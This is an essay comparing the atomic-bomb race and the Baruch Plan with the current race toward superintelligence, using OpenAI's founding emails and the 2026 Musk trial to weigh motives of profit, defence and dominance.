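German scientists were the first to split a heavy atom, and refugees from Europe such as Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein feared that Hitler would get a bomb. The historian Alex Wellerstein writes on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog that this fear peaked among American scientists in mid-1942. In June of that year, the physicist Arthur Compton warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they could be expected to drop atomic bombs in 1943, a year before American bombs were due. Compton had no intelligence about German work and assumed that German physicists were as clever as American ones. This assumption also helped his case for speeding up his own project.

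He was right that the physicists had seen the same possibilities, but wrong about what Germany would do. While the Americans were moving from research to production, the Germans decided that a bomb would take an immense effort, more than they could spare, and that nobody else was likely to succeed either. They kept only a modest research programme on reactors.

The Allies learned gradually that Germany was not close to building a bomb. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German work was not leading to one. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb program, the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he could not treat this conclusion as final while definite doubts remained. In February the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, told congressmen that "we are probably in a race with the enemy". By June he was describing the race in the past tense. In November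 Samuel Goudsmit, who led the scientific search of captured German laboratories, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one in a reasonable time. Groves seems to have kept some doubts until the spring of 1945.

Groves was right that failing to find a secret project doesn't prove there isn't one. But by his standard almost no evidence could have ended the race before Germany surrendered. The purpose of the work was also changing. In 1943 Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, told President Roosevelt that the project's emphasis would shift if they meant to use the bomb against Japan.

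In *Rotblat Account*, the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat recalls a dinner in March 1944 at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. He heard Groves remark there that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then America's allies. Rotblat kept working because the Germans might still find a shortcut, according to *Joseph Rotblat*, a study of his life. When he learned late in 1944 that the Germans had abandoned their project, he resigned and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

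By Wellerstein's account, Rotblat was the only scientist who left Los Alamos when the German threat faded. Rotblat later said that many of his colleagues stayed because they wanted to see whether their calculations were right. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He thought most were content to let someone else decide how to use their work.

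In *Are you really in a race?*, Haydn Belfield calls the whole race a mistake and suggests that it may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade. That estimate depends on a guess about what the United States would have spent in peacetime. "Mistake" seems too harsh for 1942, when nobody outside Germany could have known that the Germans were giving up. It fits 1944 better, when officials did not slow down despite good evidence that their rival had dropped out. Someone who wants to build superintelligence only to beat a worse rival could easily make the same mistake, unless they decide in advance what evidence would make them stop.

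### How the Soviet Union responded

Soviet leaders knew about the Allied work early. In October 1941 a spy in London sent Moscow a secret British report that a bomb was feasible. The report led to no action, according to the historian David Holloway (*David Holloway's Interview*, Nuclear Museum, 2018). The German army was advancing on Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin authorised a research project in September 1942, but Holloway estimates that it still had only about 1,000 people or fewer in early 1945. Stalin and Beria felt no urgency about the project even when the United States was about to test its first bomb, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995).

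The Americans destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. Two weeks later Stalin set up a special committee to build a bomb, and laboratory research became a high-priority industrial effort, according to Physics Today's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*. In January 1946 he told Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, to spare no expense. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the programme, in a country that had lost 26 or 27 million in the war.

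This is strong evidence that one country's success can make another country race. It is weaker evidence that an *attempt* will, because Soviet leaders had known about the attempt for years and done little. Their reasons were unusual, including an invasion and a police chief who distrusted his own spies. But if today's governments also fail to take a project seriously until it succeeds, a bid for a singleton might provoke less of a race than critics expect. Stalin could respond late because the first atomic bombs did not disarm him, but a government that waited for a rival to demonstrate a superintelligence might not get the chance.

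Belfield credits "immense espionage" for the Soviet Union catching up within four years. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and Kurchatov's team followed that design to save time. Holloway thinks Soviet physicists could have built a bomb without espionage, though more slowly. Two of them had calculated by 1941 that a bomb would need only about 10 kilograms of uranium.

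Information was not enough to build a bomb, though. In August 1945 the Soviet Union didn't know where it would find the uranium for its programme. A search party in Germany had found 100 tons of uranium oxide, which Kurchatov thought saved a year on his first reactor, and prospectors found large deposits in East Germany in 1946. Later the project had to close a reactor for a year. Kurchatov had promised a bomb by 1947. The test in August 1949 astonished the Americans, but it was two years late.

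They were astonished partly because Groves believed that the United States controlled most of the raw material. In December 1945 he put its share at about 90 per cent of the world's uranium and thorium. American planners assumed in one war plan that the monopoly would probably last until 1956. Bush and the chemist James Conant had been much more accurate in September 1944, when they advised Stimson that other countries could catch up within four years.

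### Why the monopoly did not become a singleton

To turn its monopoly into a singleton, the United States would at least have had to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. Some Americans wanted to do this by force. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, name several generals who favoured it, and a military analyst, George Eliot, who proposed in 1949 that the United States threaten to bomb Soviet atomic plants unless the Soviet Union accepted international control. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had often sided with pacifists, called on the United States to threaten war as part of a plan for world peace. A member of one audience remembered him arguing for an actual nuclear attack before the Soviet Union got the bomb, on the grounds that war would come sooner or later and would be far worse if both sides had it.

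American leaders didn't adopt these proposals, for several reasons. They had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and about 50 in 1948, and they knew too little about Soviet atomic plants to target them. The Soviet army could have occupied much of Europe in response. The public was tired of war and wanted the troops home, and some officials thought that an unprovoked attack would betray American principles.

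Many officials also believed they had plenty of time. Zaidi and Dafoe think a strike would have become a realistic option if policymakers had been more alarmed about Soviet progress and had known where the plants were. If so, bad intelligence helped prevent a strike. A country that leads in AI and can see its rival catching up might feel more pressure to attack than the United States did in 1948.

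The other way to stop a Soviet bomb was by agreement. In March 1946 a group of consultants that included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the former head of Los Alamos, finished a plan for the State Department. An international authority would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous atomic facility. It would spread these facilities among several countries, so that no country would gain a large advantage if the arrangement collapsed. The plan would have put a single authority above the states, with their consent and only for atomic technology, without creating a world government.

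President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations. According to a US Energy Department history published by OSTI, Baruch made one major change: he demanded guaranteed punishment for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto. Zaidi and Dafoe think he changed more than this. His version began with a survey of Soviet resources, while the Americans would give up their bombs only at the end. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, secrecy about its research and about its uranium, and that Baruch wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue the game.

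Five days after Baruch's speech in June, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed that countries destroy all their atomic bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect, and that the veto stay. This would have disarmed the United States first, whereas Baruch's plan would have exposed the Soviet Union first. In December, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for a report that included Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

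A fairer sequence of steps might not have saved the Baruch Plan, because inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have revealed Soviet targets for American bombers. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that a bargain would have been easier if both countries had been equally strong, which is a reason to negotiate over a new weapon before anyone has it.

It is also doubtful that Stalin wanted a bargain. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables in which he approved a proposal for international inspection bodies in November 1946. But his crash programme to build a bomb was already running, and he wanted to deny the Americans any political benefit from their monopoly. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, but added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up American bombs either. We therefore can't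 tell what Stalin would have done if he had expected Truman to disarm. If he would still have kept his bomb, this was a prisoner's dilemma, in which trust would not have helped.

### The missile gap

In the late 1950s American officials again believed they were in a desperate race. Daniel Ellsberg, then a young analyst at RAND, read secret estimates in 1958 that the Soviet Union would almost certainly have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961. A force that size could have destroyed most American bombers before they took off. Belfield reports that Ellsberg worked 70-hour weeks that summer and declined to join RAND's generous pension scheme because he doubted he would live to collect.

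When the United States learned in 1961 how few missiles the Soviet Union had, Ellsberg realised he had been wrong about Soviet aims as well as numbers. Khrushchev had not used the only years when he might have built a force able to disarm the United States. Belfield estimates that the false alarm brought the build-up of intercontinental missiles forward by about five years. The Soviet Union had tested one first, in 1957, so the Americans would surely have built some anyway, but they had much less reason to hurry than they thought.

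Belfield gives two more examples. The United States built more than 2,500 bombers in the 1950s, partly because it expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range bombers. The Soviet Union only ever had 93 of the main type. In the 1970s Soviet leaders broke the treaty banning biological weapons and ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, partly because they assumed that the United States would cheat too. President Nixon had in fact closed the American programme.

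Since Belfield was looking for mistaken races, we can't use his examples to estimate how often fears of a rival are mistaken. He also mentions cases where a rival was underestimated, such as the American belief that a Soviet bomb was a decade away. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) also warns against mistaken sprints but adds that not all sprints are mistaken.

### Would restraint have worked?

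Building the atomic bomb first did not let the United States end the competition. Its success provoked a Soviet crash programme, and the number of atomic and hydrogen bombs grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

But nobody knows whether American restraint would have prevented a Soviet bomb. Soviet physicists were interested in one before the Manhattan Project existed, and Britain decided in 1941 to build its own. The physicist Niels Bohr wanted the Americans to tell Stalin about the project early and begin talks on controlling the bomb. Holloway says he agreed with Bohr when he began his history of the Soviet bomb but had changed his mind by the end, because he thinks Stalin would have wanted a bomb anyway. He still believes that more openness before Hiroshima might have reduced the later hostility between the two countries.

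The American project probably brought the Soviet bomb forward by years, given how small the Soviet effort was before Hiroshima and how much it copied from the American one. Belfield wonders whether countries could have agreed on controls if the first bomb had arrived after Stalin's death in 1953. They might have, but a slower American project could also have given Stalin time to build the first bomb.

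### How AI differs from the bomb

Several differences affect how much of this history applies to superintelligence. Some of them come from Zaidi and Dafoe.

- Governments paid for and controlled early nuclear work. Private companies do most AI development and may continue whatever governments do, so two leaders who agreed to hold back would also have to restrain their own industries.
- The bomb had no customers, and the economic value of atomic energy was still unclear, whereas AI already earns a great deal of money.
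- Stolen bomb designs still left the Soviet Union needing mines, reactors and several years. A stolen AI model needs only suitable chips, which could make a monopoly much shorter.
- Once a country can retaliate after any attack, more bombs add little. There is no obvious point at which better AI stops being useful, so a leader might go on gaining from its lead.

Perhaps the most important difference is that a bomb does nothing until people use it, whereas a superintelligence, as Katzke and Futerman point out, would act by itself. If the country that built it kept control, this ability could make its monopoly far more useful than America's monopoly on the bomb was. Truman's bombs could destroy cities but could not find hidden uranium plants or occupy the Soviet Union, both of which a superintelligence might be able to do.

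## Does the wish for dominance add to commercial and military motives?

Unlike the makers of the first atomic bombs, AI companies have customers, and armed forces want their products too. If commercial and military motives explain the whole race, giving up the idea of a singleton would do little to slow it.

A wish for dominance could still matter if it started the race, is speeding it up now, or leads people to accept dangers that they would not accept for money or defence. People who fear that somebody else will dominate also have a reason to build superintelligence first, but only people who want to dominate are seeking a singleton for themselves.

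### Someone other than Google

The best evidence about how the race began comes from emails between OpenAI's founders, many of which became public after Elon Musk sued the company. *OpenAI email archives*, a transcript on LessWrong, collects them.

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he thought humanity almost definitely could not be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI, with a nonprofit to ensure the technology belonged to the world.

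A month later Altman described the mission as creating the first general AI and using it to give individuals more power. He called this the "distributed" version of the future and said it seemed the safest. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world, and five people would decide what that meant when it wasn't obvious. He proposed himself, Musk, Bill Gates and two other wealthy technology founders. Musk replied that he agreed with everything.

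This was a plan to be first, but it doesn't quite fit the definition of a bid for a singleton, because the founders meant to share the power once they had it. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, wrote in March 2016 that many AI agents with similar capabilities could keep any one bad actor in check. Outsiders would have had only the founders' word that they would share the power. Until they did, five unelected people would have been making decisions for everyone.

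The founders feared DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google had bought in 2014. Musk told Brockman in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that its victory would be very bad news because of what he called its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". DeepMind's own slogan was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else, which is very ambitious but doesn't mention ruling the world. The emails contain no evidence that DeepMind was planning to do so.

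Musk has since given a more personal reason for founding OpenAI. Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* reports his account of an argument with Google co-founder Larry Page. Musk said that Page would not have minded AI wiping out all humans as long as the AI survived, and that Page called him a "speciesist" for caring more about people. He told the court that OpenAI existed because of this insult. One commenter on the emails doubts that the argument mattered so much. The commenter thinks Musk would have found some other fault with his competitors, because people like him want to do the most important thing and believe they can do it better than anyone else. If the commenter is right, OpenAI was founded partly out of ordinary ambition, and fear of a dictator was used to justify it.

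On the day OpenAI launched in December 2015, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind would make large counter-offers to everyone on the new team to try to kill the project. The next day, OpenAI raised its founding team's salaries by $100,000 each. This is a small example of a bid for first place making competition fiercer, though any company might try to keep a rival from hiring the best people in its field.

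### The quarrel over control

By 2017 OpenAI's founders thought they would need billions of dollars, and they began to negotiate over turning it into a company. They now feared one of their own group, as they had feared DeepMind.

In an email of 13 September 2017, Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control" of the new company, "but this will change quickly". He proposed a board that would probably grow to 16 members "if this board really ends up deciding the fate of the world", which would leave him with a quarter of the influence.

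Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, did not trust this. A week later, they told Musk that his plan gave him a path to absolute control of AGI. They said they shared his worry that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, could create an "AGI dictatorship", so it would be a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to. Musk replied that discussions were over.

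This is the commitment problem from Fearon's work on war. Musk could promise to give up control later, but by then he would have been able to break the promise. According to August 2017 notes by Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between, Brockman and Sutskever's only non-negotiable demand was an "ironclad agreement" that no one person would have absolute control. Altman testified in 2026 that Musk refused to sign a contract limiting his control to the early years, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

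The quarrel suggests that fear of a singleton can break up an alliance even when no member admits to wanting one. The four men liked and admired each other, could meet whenever they wanted and had courts that could enforce a contract between them, while governments negotiating over superintelligence would have none of these advantages.

Money also mattered to Brockman, who wrote in his private notes in 2017, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" According to *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026), he added that accepting Musk's terms would destroy both the founders' "ability to choose" and "the economics". He therefore objected to the terms over both control and money, and the notes don't show which mattered more to him.

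Brockman and Sutskever also admitted to Musk that they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions, and that they had not pressed him about control because they thought their shares were good enough. The prospect of wealth had made them less worried about a dictator for a while. So a commercial motive can distract people from fear of dominance as well as add to it.

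### What the trial added

The trial opened in Oakland in April 2026, and Musk lost. The jury found that he had waited too long to sue, so it didn't have to decide whose account of the founders' motives was true. WSOC-TV's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* says the verdict was "essentially on a technicality" and reports that Musk said he would appeal.

The testimony needs careful reading because both sides ran competing companies and were recalling conversations from nine years earlier. Altman told the court that the co-founders asked Musk what would happen to his control when he died. According to Altman, Musk said he had not thought about it much, and also said something like "maybe I should pass it to my children". If Musk meant it, the remark would be striking evidence of a wish for lasting personal power, but it may have been an idle answer to an unexpected question.

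OpenAI has an interest in presenting Musk as power-hungry. Its summary of the negotiations (OpenAI, 2024) quotes his claim that he would "unequivocally have initial control" but omits his statement that this would change quickly, although the full email appears below. Musk's lawyers similarly quoted fragments of Brockman's notes. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) prints longer extracts. In one passage, Brockman wrote that it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to take the nonprofit from Musk and convert it into a company without him.

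On the same page, OpenAI gives another motive for Musk's demands. It says he wanted $80 billion to build a self-sustaining city on Mars and told the others that he needed and deserved a majority of the shares. If so, even his wish to own most of the company may have had little to do with ruling the world.

Musk's testimony also shows that a stated aim can prove little about motives. According to Axios' *Musk casks himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026), he argued that the only way to stop AI from killing everyone was to keep it away from anyone trying to make money from it. He later acknowledged that his own AI company, xAI, was run for profit.

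The emails are better evidence than the testimony. The founders wrote them when OpenAI had no products and little prospect of a lawsuit, and in the early ones they repeatedly expressed fear that somebody else would control AGI. But some emails were recruitment pitches or moves in a negotiation, and founders who wanted Musk's money had good reason to say they shared his fears.

### How one laboratory became several

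Quarrels at OpenAI produced more competitors. Musk left the board in February 2018, saying he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla, his car company, and he started xAI in March 2023. Seven former leaders of OpenAI had already formed Anthropic, which presented itself as a more safety-minded developer. Sutskever left in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which said its only goal and only product would be a safe superintelligence.

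Each of these companies could say it had to exist because the others weren't trustworthy enough. In the precipice model, having more teams usually makes the race more dangerous. If distrust keeps splitting laboratories into more teams, people trying to prevent a bad singleton may make a bad outcome more likely.

But laboratories split for ordinary reasons too. In 1957 eight engineers left William Shockley's semiconductor company and founded Fairchild, and two of them later left Fairchild to found Intel. The eight left Shockley because he was a difficult manager and they had good ideas and could find investors, not because they feared he would become too powerful. Talented people in a fast-growing industry often leave to start rival firms, so we can infer little about AI founders' motives from the number of companies alone.

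The reasons people gave at the time are more informative. OpenAI was the clearest case of a laboratory founded out of fear of another one. Musk gave it about $38 million without owning any of it, which is hard to explain as an ordinary investment. But the gift doesn't entirely rule out a commercial motive, because OpenAI says that in early 2017 Musk had some of its researchers spend significant time fixing Tesla's self-driving software.

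### Would there have been a race anyway?

OpenAI was founded partly out of fear of dominance, but companies were already competing intensely for AI researchers. In February 2016 Brockman listed what other companies were paying. Google was paying one researcher $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in shares a year. Facebook was paying another $800,000 and had verbally offered a third about $1.25 million. Apple was offering $550,000 plus shares. Companies were spending this money long before any of them could have hoped to dominate the world, presumably because they wanted better search engines, advertising and voice assistants.

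OpenAI couldn't match these sums. Its founding team received $275,000 a year and a small share in Y Combinator's investments. A person earning $765,000 at Google would have given up most of that income to join. Researchers who accepted this must have wanted something besides immediate pay, but it could have been the mission, the chance to work with Sutskever or the freedom to publish.

Google was also far ahead in equipment. In July 2017 Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, its other AI laboratory, had about 100,000 graphics processors, the chips that train AI systems; OpenAI had 600. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had bought DeepMind without help from OpenAI's founders and could easily pay for it. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Tesla, put DeepMind's 2016 operating expenses at about $250 million, excluding computing. That was little more than 1 per cent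 of Alphabet's profit that year, which was about $20 billion.

So Google would have continued without OpenAI, but it might have faced less competition. One commenter on the emails argues that Musk "dramatically" heated up the race to AGI, in which DeepMind had previously had no real competitor. Later events strengthen this argument. OpenAI had formed to prevent a dictatorship, but the success of ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022, set off a commercial race as Google and others hurried out similar products.

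Nobody knows how long that commercial race would have taken to start without OpenAI. Google's researchers had published the main technique behind ChatGPT in 2017, and another company might have released a similar product a year or two after ChatGPT came out. Fear of dominance may therefore have affected when the race started more than whether it did. But even a year or two could matter if safety research needed the time.

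### Donations and investments

Commercial investment now funds the race, whatever started it. OpenAI's early history suggests that fear of dominance is an effective way to attract founders but a much less effective way to raise money for computers.

Altman and Brockman had planned to announce about $100 million in funding. Musk told them to announce $1 billion, to avoid sounding hopeless beside Google and Facebook, and promised to cover whatever others did not give. He eventually gave a small fraction of that. By November 2017 he was telling Brockman, according to Brockman's notes, that he had unexpectedly provided 70 per cent of the cash. Others named on the website had given nothing. Musk predicted that donors would "run to the hills" when they heard that OpenAI wanted $10 billion.

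Brockman reported in January 2018 that OpenAI's potential backers had some appetite for donations and a "very large appetite" for investments. They heard the same pitch in both cases, including the claim that AGI could arrive within ten years. The prospect of profit therefore helped OpenAI raise money much more than the goal of protecting the world from Google did.

In March 2019 OpenAI created a company whose first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in. An investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and OpenAI's nonprofit would keep anything above that. A limit that high would affect investors only if OpenAI became extremely valuable. The company said it expected to become that valuable if it succeeded, so its founders were planning for a prize far larger than an ordinary software business, while also raising money from people who wanted a return. OpenAI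 has since given its investors ordinary shares without such a limit.

The importance of each motive seems to have changed over time. In 2016 OpenAI's main difficulty was hiring brilliant people, and its mission to stop one company from controlling AGI helped it recruit them. In November 2017 Brockman still thought that $150 million would be enough for the following year and that more money would not make the team any faster. Once training needed billions of dollars, the mission was no longer enough. Commercial investment probably accounts for most of the speed since then, because only a business could attract that much money, though the fear of one company controlling AGI may still help some companies recruit.

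### What a high valuation can't tell us

By May 2026 investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's SpaceX, which had bought xAI, were all planning very large stock market listings. These sums do not prove that investors expect anyone to dominate the world.

Ordinary profit is enough to explain valuations like OpenAI's. In January 2018, when Karpathy argued that OpenAI could not seriously compete with Google, he described Google as an $800 billion company. Its parent had earned about $20 billion in 2016, or about one dollar for every 40 dollars of value. At the same ratio, OpenAI would need to earn about $21 billion a year to justify its 2026 valuation. That is a lot for a young company, but several technology companies earn more without governing the world.

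The same valuation also fits a bet on dominance. An investor who saw a 1 per cent chance of a prize worth $85 trillion, and otherwise nothing, would value the company at about the same amount. The price alone cannot show which of these the investor had in mind.

There is still reason to doubt that most shareholders hope for a singleton. A share is worth something only if the company has to respect its owners' rights, and a company that no court or government could overrule could keep all its profits. People who buy shares are therefore betting that the law will still bind the company after it succeeds, though probably few have thought about it this way.

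The people running OpenAI may have different hopes from the people funding it. Brockman's stake has been worth about $30 billion, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI's president Greg Brockman wanted a billion dollars*. This doesn't prove that he was after money all along, since he would have become rich even if he had cared only about AGI. A founder who already has more money than he can spend may still have other ambitions. Musk was already one of the richest people in the world when he demanded control of OpenAI.

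### What Washington and Beijing seem to want

Governments have a military motive as well as a commercial one. Ordinary military advantage is different from dominance over everyone, though people often confuse the two. A country with an ordinary advantage might have better drones or find enemy submarines sooner. It could win some wars it would otherwise lose, but its rivals could still defend themselves or retaliate. A country that wanted a singleton would have to permanently remove its rivals' ability to do either.

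How the United States treats its allies' AI systems can show whether it wants a singleton or only an advantage over China. A powerful British or Japanese system helps it against China, but if it wants a singleton, it has to regard even an ally's system as a possible threat.

By this test, American policy looks more like a contest for ordinary advantage. The AI Action Plan of 2025 mentions "global dominance" in its first line, but then describes the benefits of having the largest AI industry, such as setting technical standards and gaining economic and military strength. It also recommends exporting American chips, models and software to allies. Selling advanced Nvidia chips to China fits a commercial motive even better. We would not expect any of this from a government that thought the first country to build superintelligence would rule the rest.

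In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a Manhattan Project-like programme, which is better evidence of a wish to be first. But the commission was advising Congress, so its recommendation was not government policy. In 2017 Brockman expected OpenAI to go from a nonprofit to a company and then to a "Government project", with two question marks in place of a date. Nine years later, the law professor Dorothy Lund observed that for-profit companies, not a government-led initiative, were developing the technology. A government that expected the winner to take everything would have a strong reason to bring the work under its own control. But it might still leave the work to private companies because it hadn't yet understood what they were building, or because it thought it could take them over later.

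China's published aims are mostly about using AI widely. In July 2017 Musk sent Brockman a *New York Times* article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. OpenAI's summary of the article mentions agriculture, manufacturing, security and surveillance. These are the aims of a government that wants a richer country and firmer control of its own population. Musk commented that the Chinese would "do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop". He thought this might be another reason to change OpenAI's plans, and Brockman completely agreed.

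That exchange shows how a rival's ordinary ambitions can look like a bid for dominance. China said it wanted to lead an industry, and two Americans who already believed that winning the race would be decisive treated this as a reason to raise more money and perhaps involve the government.

Chinese companies such as DeepSeek also publish the weights of some of their best models, which anyone can then run or modify. A country trying to be the only one with powerful AI would be foolish to allow this, so the releases are evidence against a Chinese bid for dominance.

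The evidence is weaker than it looks, because a developer can be open while it is behind and become secretive as it gets closer to success. In January 2016, Sutskever told his co-founders that sharing everything was the right short-term strategy because it helped with recruitment, but that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI. He thought it was "totally OK to not share the science" as long as everyone benefited in the end, and Musk agreed. China's government could be thinking the same way, and its public plans wouldn't reveal it.

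### How the motives would differ in practice

People can easily lie about their motives or misunderstand them, so the table lists rough predictions of what each motive would lead a developer to do.

| Motive | Spend before there are customers? | Keep a profitable system secret? | Share with others? | Accept a risk of catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | Yes, if sales look likely later | Only if it earns more that way | Investors get a share of the profit | Yes, if others would bear most of the harm |
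| Ordinary defence | Yes, with public money | From enemies, but less from allies | With allies | Some, especially in wartime |
| Fear of a rival's dominance | Yes | From the feared rival | Yes, once the danger has passed | A lot, if the rival is close |
| Wish for one's own dominance | Yes | From everyone | Perhaps wealth, but not control | A lot, to avoid losing the prize |

OpenAI spent several years without a product, and Safe Superintelligence began with no plan to sell anything until it had built its superintelligence. This rules out a wish for quick profit, but not for profit later. Drug companies also spend years on research before they can sell a pill, and their investors wait because the pill may be extremely profitable. Only the early donations to OpenAI are hard to explain by profit, and they are better explained by a fear that Google would dominate than by a wish for OpenAI to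 do so.

Whether a company sells its most powerful system could be a better test, since a company that wanted only money normally would. OpenAI and Anthropic have both kept stronger models for themselves, but safety problems or a shortage of chips could also explain this. The evidence would be much stronger if a company withheld a safe, finished system that it could sell at a profit and used it to extend its lead.

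Willingness to share control is a better test of whether a developer wants dominance than willingness to share wealth, because someone who ruled the world could still be generous. In September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that they would give up their shares and personal control and make themselves "easily firable" if that was necessary to work with him. This is some evidence that they didn't want to rule, though an offer made during a negotiation is weaker evidence than actually giving up control.

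OpenAI's checks on control were tested in 2023, when its board removed Altman as chief executive, citing concerns about his honesty and his resistance to oversight. He returned five days later, after employees protested. The employees may have trusted him more than the board did, or they may have worried about the value of their shares, but either way the board could not keep out a leader it had dismissed. The founders had worried about this problem in 2017, when Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that a company on track to build AGI would be much more important than any individual.

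This doesn't show that Altman wants to dominate the world, since many chief executives resist their boards and want to keep their jobs. But a developer's rivals can't safely assume that its formal rules would restrain whoever was in charge if it built a superintelligence.

### How much danger would each motive justify?

A simple example with invented values illustrates how the motives differ in their effect on safety. Suppose a developer has a 50 per cent chance of winning if it works at a careful pace, with no risk of catastrophe. Rushing would raise its chance of winning to 70 per cent but add some risk of a catastrophe, which the developer values at −400. The table shows the highest added risk at which rushing would still be worthwhile.

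| Motive | Value of winning | Value of coming second | Highest added risk worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | 100 | 60 | 1.6% |
| Ordinary defence | 100 | 40 | 2.5% |
| Wish to dominate | 300 | 60 | 7.6% |
| Fear of a rival's dominance | 100 | −100 | 9.1% |
| Both the wish and the fear | 300 | −100 | 13.8% |

A company that wants profit can do quite well in second place, so it has little reason to risk catastrophe. A developer that fears living under its rival has much more reason to take that risk, even if winning would bring it nothing extra. The wish for dominance and the fear of it also strengthen each other, because rivals have reason to fear a developer that wants to rule.

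The example may understate the risks a company would take for profit, because it assumes that the developer counts all of the harm from a catastrophe. If a company worth $852 billion caused an accident that did $10 trillion of damage, its shareholders would lose at most $852 billion, less than a tenth of the total. A company that ignored the rest might take very large risks even if it didn't want dominance. Human extinction is different because it would kill the shareholders too, but people can easily persuade themselves that it won't happen.

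A developer's willingness to accept danger therefore doesn't prove that it wants or fears dominance. Commercial pressure alone is enough to explain why OpenAI shortened its safety tests and Anthropic weakened its promise to pause. The long training pauses of 2026 suggest that developers were not in an all-out race for dominance, at least at that stage.

There is also direct evidence that founders tried to resist the temptation. In January 2018 Brockman wrote to Musk that "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." He wanted OpenAI to communicate an outlook of "better red than dead", a Cold War slogan meaning that living under communism is better than dying in a nuclear war. He said that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a "down-to-the-wire race". In terms of the precipice model, Brockman was arguing for an enmity well below 1.

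It is hard to know how far the company would have acted on this. Brockman put the passage under the heading "Moral high ground", which he called OpenAI's biggest tool, so he was thinking about its reputation as well as its conduct. Musk seems to have seen the stakes differently. The previous autumn he had tried to persuade the others to merge OpenAI into Tesla, and he warned on the day of Brockman's email that everyone except Google would be "consigned to irrelevance" without immediate and dramatic action.

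A later email from Musk shows how badly people can misjudge their position in a race. In December 2018 he wrote that, unless OpenAI changed dramatically, the probability of its being relevant beside Google was "0%. Not 1%". Three years earlier he had thought that DeepMind might win everything. A developer that believes it is about to lose permanently may accept dangers that would look absurd if it knew how the race would turn out.

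### Are profit and defence enough?

The strongest case that commercial and military motives are enough to explain the race starts in 2016, when Google, Facebook and Apple were already competing fiercely on salary for researchers. Google also had far more computing power than anyone who was worried about an AGI dictatorship. OpenAI, which shared that worry, raised too little in donations and started to grow quickly only when it could offer investors a return. Since then the largest companies have behaved much like other technology companies, releasing products to beat each other's and preparing to sell shares to the public. Governments have mostly pursued growth, security and exports. On this view, if everyone stopped believing in a singleton tomorrow, investors would still want AI agents that can do office work and generals would still want better weapons.

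The case is weak where it assumes that investors and generals would want *AGI* as much as they want useful AI. A bank needs a system that can read contracts, but doesn't need one that can outthink every person alive. Companies could have concentrated on narrower products, which might have been cheaper and safer. People who expected the winner to gain a decisive advantage set out to build the most general system they could, years before there was a market for it. OpenAI's founders, for example, chose that goal before they found customers.

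The pursuit of AGI may no longer depend on hopes or fears about a singleton. General systems turned out to be good products because one model can write letters, translate documents and fix software. A company could therefore pursue AGI for profit alone and, without ever having feared or wanted a singleton, build the technology that might make one possible.

The effects of OpenAI's founding motive are hard to undo. If Altman and Musk had both decided in 2015 that no one could dominate the world with AI, OpenAI would probably not have existed, and the commercial race might have started later or aimed at something narrower. If every AI executive reached the same conclusion today, the race would slow much less, because their companies would still have customers, debts and shareholders.

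States are in a different position because their largest increase in effort may be yet to come. The United States and China already want AI for their economies and armed forces, but neither appears to have made an all-out effort to reach superintelligence first. Those motives give them reason to spend heavily, but either could have reason to spend almost anything if it believed the other was about to become permanently dominant.

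## Can a leader win the race and then slow down?

If somebody is going to build superintelligence soon, it seems better for a careful developer to do it than a careless one. A careful developer with a long lead can stop just short of the goal, spend several months making its system safe and still finish first. In a close race, stopping could let a rival finish first. Defenders of racing therefore argue that narrow leads are dangerous and that careful people should try to build a wide lead.

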